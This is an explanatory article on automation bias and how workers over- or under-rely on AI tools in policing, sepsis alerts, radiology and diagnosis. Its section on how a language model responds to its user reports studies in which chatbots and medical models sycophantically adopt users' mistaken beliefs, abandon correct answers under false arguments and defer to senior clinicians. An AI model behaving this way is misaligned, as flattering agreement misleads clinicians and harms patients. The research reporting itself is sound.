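Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's case, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. After the software suggested Dillon, a restaurant employee picked his photograph from a line-up, and police obtained a warrant. According to the ACLU, which represents him, police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby.

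The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, so a witness comparing him with random strangers was likely to pick him for the same reason. The line-up was therefore not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it. This is a serious weakness of line-ups, which are a common suggestion for preventing such arrests. After police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly identified Angela Lipps, an expert told A&E that officers should have shown witnesses her photograph among several others. Checking where she had been at the time of the crime would have been a better test, because her whereabouts did not depend on what she looked like.

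Many police forces already have a rule against relying on a face recognition match alone. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local police department treated matches only as leads, and that the detective failed to verify his identity. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to continue (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and found that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. In Fargo, the match came from a neighbouring force's software, and the department had no formal policy on face recognition until March 2026 (PPC Land, *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*).

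Nate Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, attributes such arrests partly to automation bias. That is plausible, but an officer could also skip the checks without trusting the software much. An investigation takes hours of police time, while the harm from a mistake falls almost entirely on the person arrested. Lipps spent five months in jail. Rulings like the one in Kentucky could change that balance by making officers bear some of the consequences themselves.

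### Who takes the blame

Liability can also fall on people who had little chance of preventing the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the worker nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

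The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues also discuss, is an extreme example. Because of faulty accounting software, 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongly prosecuted for taking money. The people who relied too much on the software were their accusers, who accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

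Whether it is fair to blame a worker for following a tool depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to do otherwise. If Osorio's allegations are correct, the detective had a clear rule to follow and could have investigated further before seeking a warrant. A nurse in Susan's position has no authority over the schedule, and Wells and Park report that hospitals often give nurses no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

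The distinction also matters for safety because the threat of punishment may persuade someone to do a check they could already have done, but it does not give them time for more checks. A pharmacist with two hours for checking can still examine only 24 of the 60 doses, however severe the penalty for missing an error in the other 36.

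## Ignoring good advice, and whether people and AI do better together

Workers short of time may miss a tool's errors, but they may also ignore its correct warnings. If no one reads a warning about a patient, that patient gets no benefit from the tool, however accurate it is.

### How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Every false alarm interrupts a worker and makes the next alarm seem less likely to be real. True and false alarms often look or sound the same, so a worker who learns to respond slowly to false ones may also respond slowly to true ones. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue.

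Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a well-documented example. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the US software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk from hospital records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed about two-thirds of the cases, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

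The COVID-19 pandemic increased the number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts about three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the hospitals had 43% more alerts despite having 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct. The remaining patients were probably sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses still had to deal with them.

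Epic released an improved model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In Michigan, which had the lowest figure, the model would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients. About 25 of those patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss another 16 who had it. A nurse who ignored every alert would usually be right, but 25 patients would lose a warning that typically came seven hours before their clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

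Those figures count each patient once, but the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. When every score is counted, staff would have to assess 24 to 69 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within four hours. At five minutes per alert, that is two to almost six hours of work. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in another group of patients, where the model's warnings were right 14.5% of the time when counted by patient but 4% when counted by score.

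*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Doctors can act on an alert without acknowledging it, so staff may have acted on some of the other 87%. But clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

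Ignoring a good alert can harm patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a different sepsis system, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so other differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the gap.

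Studies disagree on whether false alarms themselves make people slower. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study at a children's hospital, found that nurses took longer to respond when a patient's monitor had recently sounded more alarms that needed no action. In a later study of 38 nurses, the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms recorded in that later study needed action.

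The nurses in the later study seem to have ranked alarms by urgency. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4. They took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced ones in 8.8. The experienced nurses' slower responses could reflect better judgement or a habit of ignoring alarms. Only 50 alarms needed action, so the study is weak evidence about whether the wait harmed patients.

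### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

People have good reason to doubt an alert that is usually false, but they also undervalue tools that are more accurate than they are. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the opinions of five experienced chest specialists.

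The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its estimates clearly influenced them but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that combining the radiologists' judgements and the AI's estimates in the best way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the AI could have helped.

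To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds before seeing the AI

The AI's evidence is the amount by which its estimate, taken alone, should shift the log odds. An ideal decision-maker would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the evidence the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

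Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the AI then puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence of disease, because it is three times the usual rate. With the weights above, the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 59%. But an X-ray that a radiologist puts at 50% would normally get more than 30% from the AI, so the AI's score may be a reason to lower the estimate.

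The researchers calculated that radiologists moved in the wrong direction like this in about 23% of assessments, where seeing the AI took them an average of 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' answer. In another 25%, they moved the right way without overshooting and got 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52%, they moved the right way but could overshoot, and they ended up 3.2 points further away. These effects almost cancel out.

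Double counting, which Amin and colleagues had also modelled, caused the harm. Automation neglect alone would not have made anyone worse, because a person who moves only part of the way in the right direction still improves. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, since they would move further in the wrong direction whenever they misjudged what its estimate added.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Neither result shows what happens after years with a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others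 accepted nearly all. The drop could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a reliable tool or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Patient deaths did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of missed or false diagnoses.

### A model that outscored the doctors using it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial from late 2023 that many people have cited as evidence of under-reliance. Fifty US physicians had an hour for up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

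Some physicians in the trial may never have received GPT-4's correct answers, because they wrote their own prompts without training, so the trial does not show that they saw those answers and rejected them. For the test of GPT-4 alone, the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts. They suggest that training physicians to write better prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software, might close the gap. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through six cases, so its advantage over physicians working without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

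### The average across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that one group averaged 5 points higher than the other.

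People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI on its own. The researchers' 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with figures of 0.64 and −0.23.

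Many studies make the easier comparison, between people working with AI and people working without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 86% reported benefits. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. A hospital that reads only the other 31 could learn that AI helps its doctors but miss that the doctors make the AI's answers worse.

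The averages are weak evidence about any particular workplace. About 93% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and the tasks ranged from making decisions to creating content. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because the better performer between the human alone and the AI alone was chosen after the scores were known, and the higher scorer is more likely to have been lucky. The 2026 review also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it does not cover many of the alarms and risk scores that frontline workers use.

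Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of people and AI working alone. However, experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. They treat the result as an idea for future experiments.

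AI agents carried out the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and will keep updating it. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI from a different company also checked 30 at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. That AI found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the results it checked. These samples are small, and two AI systems can make the same mistake. An eligible paper that the agents wrongly discarded at the start would never reach the later checks.

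### The argument for removing the human check

If a tool makes fewer errors than the people who use it, and people with the tool make more errors than the tool alone, the human check costs money and makes decisions worse. The employer should then drop it. This was the case in the earlier example, where a worker scored 890 with a tool that scored 900 alone.

The reasoning is sound if all errors matter equally and both conditions hold, but an employer has to test those conditions in its own workplace. The −0.35 figure does not establish them, because in some of the experiments the person outperformed the AI, which by the same logic would be a reason to remove the AI.

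Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a tool makes 100 errors and people make 200, but 10 of the tool's errors are serious and only 2 of the people's are. If a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 100, the tool's errors do 1,090 units of harm and the people's do 398. That would justify keeping a human check if it caught the serious errors. But people in the flight simulators often missed an automated system's single failure when they had other work, so an employer cannot assume that a human check would catch them.

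Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide whether an X-ray shows a cloudy area in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. This plan uses the AI's own estimate to choose which cases go to radiologists, so it offers little protection against confident mistakes like the one in Rainey and colleagues' X-ray study.

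A tool that is better on average may also stop being better when conditions change. The original Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When COVID-19 arrived, the university paused its alerts because of nurses' reports. A hospital could also have noticed the change by counting alerts, so the episode is better evidence for monitoring the tool and being able to switch it off than for checking every output. But counting alerts would not reveal cases the tool had begun to miss, so the hospital would still need some regular checks.

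Another problem is that a single AI tool can make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas radiologists have different weaknesses, so one may catch a sign that another misses. By August 2025, the updated Epic model was running in 731 hospitals. Human checks help only if they add something independent. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that radiologists made less use of a patient's clinical history when they also saw an AI's prediction, and that the reduction was about 2.6 times as large as would have been rational. A radiologist who reads the case before seeing the AI's prediction, or without seeing it at all, is therefore a better safeguard than one who reviews the AI's answer.

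Some decisions also need a person who can explain them, hear objections and correct mistakes, but that person does not have to approve every output in advance. Requiring a signature from someone with no time to check mainly creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A hospital can instead accept responsibility for a tool and still give patients someone to appeal to. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it, so there is little evidence on whether requiring a signature makes care safer.

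These objections support dividing the work more than having a person review everything. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that people should move towards verification and oversight, but that could mean watching for the rare failures that people tend to miss. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol propose separate roles for AI and radiologists. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest.

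Agarwal and colleagues' calculation supports this kind of division, but it assumes that radiologists would read their share of cases as they did in the experiment. If they knew that the AI had already taken the clear cases, they might expect every remaining scan to be difficult and judge it differently.

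## Changing the display, the model's answers and the training

Software designers can help a pharmacist make better use of limited time by making each check quicker or pointing to the outputs that most need one. They can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. All of these changes can backfire, for example by making wrong advice look well supported or by using up the time people have for checking.

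### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for a recommendation. It can be a heatmap on a scan, a list of the factors that raised a risk score or a paragraph of reasoning. In theory, a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the advice based on it. But reasons also make advice more persuasive, and software can produce plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

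*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Suppose a pharmacist skips a check because it takes 5 minutes and is worth only 3.5 minutes of their time. If the software displayed a child's weight next to the recommended dose per kilogram, the check might take one minute and become worth doing. A heatmap saves much less time, because a radiologist still has to read the scan to know whether the highlighted area matters.

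Explanations can also have two opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers measured the attitudes but did not vary them experimentally, so they cannot be sure that the attitudes caused the errors.

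The format of an explanation may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

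| What radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but it had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every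 format. In those cases, the list did about as well (95.8% accuracy against 94.0%).

The high figures for the list are a reason for concern, though GPT-4 did not make its errors on the same cases in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses may look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not find the safest one by asking staff which they prefer.

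### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A language model can also link its answer to sources, which should make the answer easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

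Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their use of the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the physician was right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

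Chanda and colleagues rightly call the fall from 92% to 35% a safety risk. But when a citation seemed supportive and only one of the two answers was right, CORA had the right one in 121 of 144 cases (84%), so following it was a sensible policy, though it sometimes led physicians to the wrong answer. Without a supportive citation, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such cases, so physicians who mostly rejected its answer were relying on it too little.

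The physicians supplied the ratings, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been quicker to see support in a citation. The 35% also comes from only 23 decisions. Still, a real source on the right topic can fail to settle the question, and a busy doctor may check only that the source exists. Displaying the exact passage beside the claim would make it quicker to check whether the source supports it.

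### Cognitive forcing

A common version of cognitive forcing has four steps:

1. The screen shows the case and hides the advice.
2. The worker records an answer.
3. The software reveals its recommendation.
4. The worker keeps or changes the answer and gives a reason.

The second step makes the worker look at the evidence and form a first judgement to compare with the advice. In the fourth step, the software should ask for a reason whether the worker accepts or rejects the advice, so that accepting is not the easier choice.

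In another version, Buçinca and colleagues had people consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes versions for language models, in which people read the material first, highlight parts of it or come up with their own answer.

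Workers find ways around tools that annoy them. A pharmacist could type any number in the second step just to get to the recommendation. An extra minute on each of 60 doses would also take up one of the two hours that the pharmacist in the earlier example has for checking, which is enough time for 12 full checks. Cognitive forcing is therefore easier to justify for a few dangerous drugs than for every prescription.

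*AI Watchdog* concludes that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but the evidence comes from single decisions and does not show how people respond after seeing the same prompt many times. Forcing may also improve how much people rely on advice without improving their choice of when to rely on it, as the reanalysis of predictions about re-arrest found.

### Confidence signals

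A confidence signal shows how likely a recommendation is to be right, so people can concentrate their checks where errors are likely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

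The rating came from the average confidence of three language models. Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the light would be red if that average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which had also given the advice.

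That overlap could hide a warning. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80% and the two outside models are each 75% confident in a recommendation. Their average alone would turn the light red. If GPT-5.1 is 100% confident in its own answer, including it raises the average to 83% and turns the light orange.

The trial may not have exposed this problem, because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 could have detected a planted error as readily as the other models did, but it is less likely to detect an error that it made itself and would make again.

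An average gain across sound and faulty recommendations also cannot show what doctors do when the rating is wrong. A red light on good advice could lead them to reject it, and an orange or green light on bad advice could stop them from checking it. Suppose that 100 of a tool's recommendations are wrong and that doctors catch 50 of them without a rating. With a traffic light that turns red for 40 of the 100, they catch 36 of those 40. To catch more errors overall than before, they must also catch more than 14 of the other 60, of which they would have caught about 30 without the light. The light can therefore help even if doctors become somewhat less careful when it isn't red, but if they check only red cases, they will miss more errors than before.

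A hospital could measure this by planting errors under lights of each colour. It would also need to test the benchmark accuracy and the lights separately, since every physician in the treatment group saw both.

### Who answers first

Having a clinician answer before the AI does should reduce anchoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physician-first and AI-first orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. In both orders, the system could summarize where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

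Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher than those who went before the AI (95% CI 1.1 to 16). They also took about 10.5 minutes per case compared with 11.5, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

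This is evidence against assuming that answering before consulting the AI is always better, but it does not show which order is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a procedure that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how often physicians in each group adopted wrong advice. When physicians answered first, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

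The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with the AI's answers shifting toward the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answer did not reliably prevent this. A physician might take such a list as independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own guess. To avoid this, the software could have the model answer from the patient's record alone, store that answer, and show it only after the physician has responded.

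### Showing advice only in selected cases

Software could also withhold advice where it is likely to do harm. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar cited the chest X-ray experiment in which AI did not help radiologists on average. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, but its uncertain advice worsened their performance. He proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

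This would save time and reduce the number of doubtful suggestions on the screen, but it would not catch confident mistakes by either the AI or the radiologist. Staff might also learn to assume that a blank screen means the AI found nothing. To prevent that omission error, the display would have to distinguish "no abnormality found" from "advice withheld".

### Practice with planted faults

General lessons about AI seem insufficient alone, since physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Practice with planted faults lets people miss a tool's error and then find out. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's study of complacency in a simulated process plant, people who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. That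 was a small laboratory experiment, and more thorough checking does not guarantee that people will catch more errors.

Medical schools are beginning to add practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked with a chatbot. Schools would need to test students weeks later, with new kinds of error, to show that the students had learned more than how to spot the faults in the exercise.

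An employer could also plant faults during real work. If software gets 1% of doses wrong, a pharmacist who handles 60 doses a shift will encounter an error about every other shift. Two planted faults per shift would raise the apparent error rate to about 4%, which might keep the pharmacist checking. The hospital would also learn what share of planted faults its staff catch. But the system must withdraw every fault before it reaches a patient, and checking the extra errors takes time from other work. Staff who come to expect tricks may also start rejecting good advice. If the planted faults are all ten-fold overdoses, staff will not learn from them to notice a drug that is wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

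### How a language model responds to its user

Unlike a fixed alarm, a chatbot can reinforce a worker's mistake by adapting its answer to what the worker says. If a nurse suggests a wrong cause for a patient's symptoms and the model agrees, the nurse becomes more confident in the mistake. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured the effect of a chatbot's agreeableness on 24 students new to machine learning. Each student used two chatbots to find faults in programs that trained simple models. One chatbot endorsed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and finished with worse results. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

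The comparison exaggerates what an ordinary chatbot could achieve by being less agreeable, because the researchers gave the solutions to a hidden part of the system so that it could identify each misconception. A model used at work would often fail to detect the user's mistake. The students' ratings are still a reason not to use satisfaction surveys to test safety.

Medical models also change their answers to agree with the people they talk to. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models switched their leading diagnosis to a simulated patient's mistaken belief in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% for beliefs close to the right diagnosis, the kind of mistake a worker is most likely to make and least likely to notice.

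Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* that three models changed about 30% of their initially correct decisions to the wrong answer when a clinician gave a plausible but false argument. The models did not reliably distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Simply training them to hold their position would not solve this, because good arguments also helped them correct their own errors.

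The clinician's rank also affected the models' answers. When a clinician stated an answer without reasons, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 were several times more likely to adopt it from a specialist than from a medical student. Both models were less accurate when a student gave the correct answer than when nobody offered an opinion. A junior nurse who has noticed something important could therefore get less help from the model than a senior doctor who has not. Giving reasons made a large difference. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its errors when a student gave a valid argument, compared with 36% when a specialist gave only the answer.

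Vague statements of confidence, such as "90% confident", would not help users much. When the clinician gave no reasons, the models' stated confidence averaged 89 to 91 out of 100 for wrong decisions and 91 to 92 for right ones. A specific doubt, such as "there is no kidney test in the record since March", is probably more useful because a worker can act on it. Zhu and colleagues tested only the models, so we don't know whether specific doubts would lead users to catch more errors.

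### A second model as a check

Hospitals could have a second model review the first one's advice. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes and whether it examines the case itself or accepts the first model's advice.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied the second problem in software security. They asked language models to look for vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of faulty and repaired functions, and gave the models notes that appeared to come from a code analysis program. Some notes included a false statement that a necessary safety check was present, and others a false warning that one was missing.

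False assurances lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. This resembles how people tend to check for a problem when an alarm sounds but are less likely to check when it doesn't.

Instructing the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked in early tests but failed on new examples. Liu and Gao then had the model verify each note against the code in a separate step, and showed it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. For another model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

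In code, the function contains much of the evidence needed to test a note, whereas a patient's record may omit the decisive symptom. The experiment still suggests that a reviewing model should receive the patient's data without the first model's conclusion, reach its own answer, and then report any disagreement. Even then, two models that learned from similar texts may share a mistake. If the first model makes 100 errors and the second independently catches 80% of them, 20 remain. If 50 of the 100 come from a misconception that both share, the second catches only 40 (80% of the other 50), and 60 remain. Staff who believe that two systems have checked the answer may be less likely to look for the remaining errors.

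### Questions and contrary evidence

A reflection machine asks users questions and leaves the answers to them. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend it for decisions that allow some time for thought. It might ask a doctor why the tool made its recommendation, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether an unusual feature of the patient matters. *AI Watchdog* summarises a related experiment in which people judged information better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

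The model can also ask poor questions. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a poor question is less dangerous than wrong advice because it does not assert a fact. But it could still mislead, since "Have you considered pneumonia?" draws attention to pneumonia and away from other diagnoses. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory questions can become a formality, and propose follow-up questions that depend on what the user has written. Those take longer to answer, and the exchanges may still become superficial over months of use.

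Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss "defeaters", signals that give the user a reason to doubt a recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, and a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion. On the Royal Majesty, an undercutting defeater could have been a large message on the map that the GPS signal was lost and the position was an estimate. A rebutting defeater could have shown the Loran-C position beside the GPS position. Either would have made it almost effortless for the crew to do a check they neglected.

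Defeaters work best when they are rare and specific. Too many would overload users or lead them to click through out of habit, as Jovchevski and colleagues concede. Nurses who already receive dozens of sepsis alerts for each useful one would probably not read frequent defeaters.

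## What frontline workers know that the tool does not

Software can warn people only about problems that appear in its data. A nurse can see that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, and a hotline worker can hear what a caller is afraid of. A worker who overrides a tool because of such information will improve the decision if the tool lacked that information and the worker weighs it correctly.

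### When an extra fact should change the estimate

Suppose a tool puts a patient's risk of a condition at 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9. A nurse notices a sign that is nine times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. Multiplying the odds by nine makes them even, so the risk is now 50%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients with a score of 10%, 100 have the condition and 900 do not. If 45% of the first group and 5% of the second have the sign, then 45 patients in each group have it, so half of the patients with the sign have the condition.

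If the tool had already used the sign, its 10% would be the risk for patients who have it. A nurse who raised that to 50% would be counting the evidence twice, as radiologists did when they treated an AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent. Many cases fall in between. For example, the tool may lack the sign but have a blood test that often goes with it. If, among patients with the same blood result, the sign is only three times as common in those who are ill as in those who are not, the odds become 3 to 9 and the risk 25%. The nurse therefore needs to know both what the sign means and what information the tool uses.

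The absence of the sign is informative too, since 55 (6%) of the 910 patients without it have the condition. A nurse who raises the estimate to 50% when the sign is present but leaves it at 10% when it is absent will expect 136 cases among the 1,000 patients instead of 100.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

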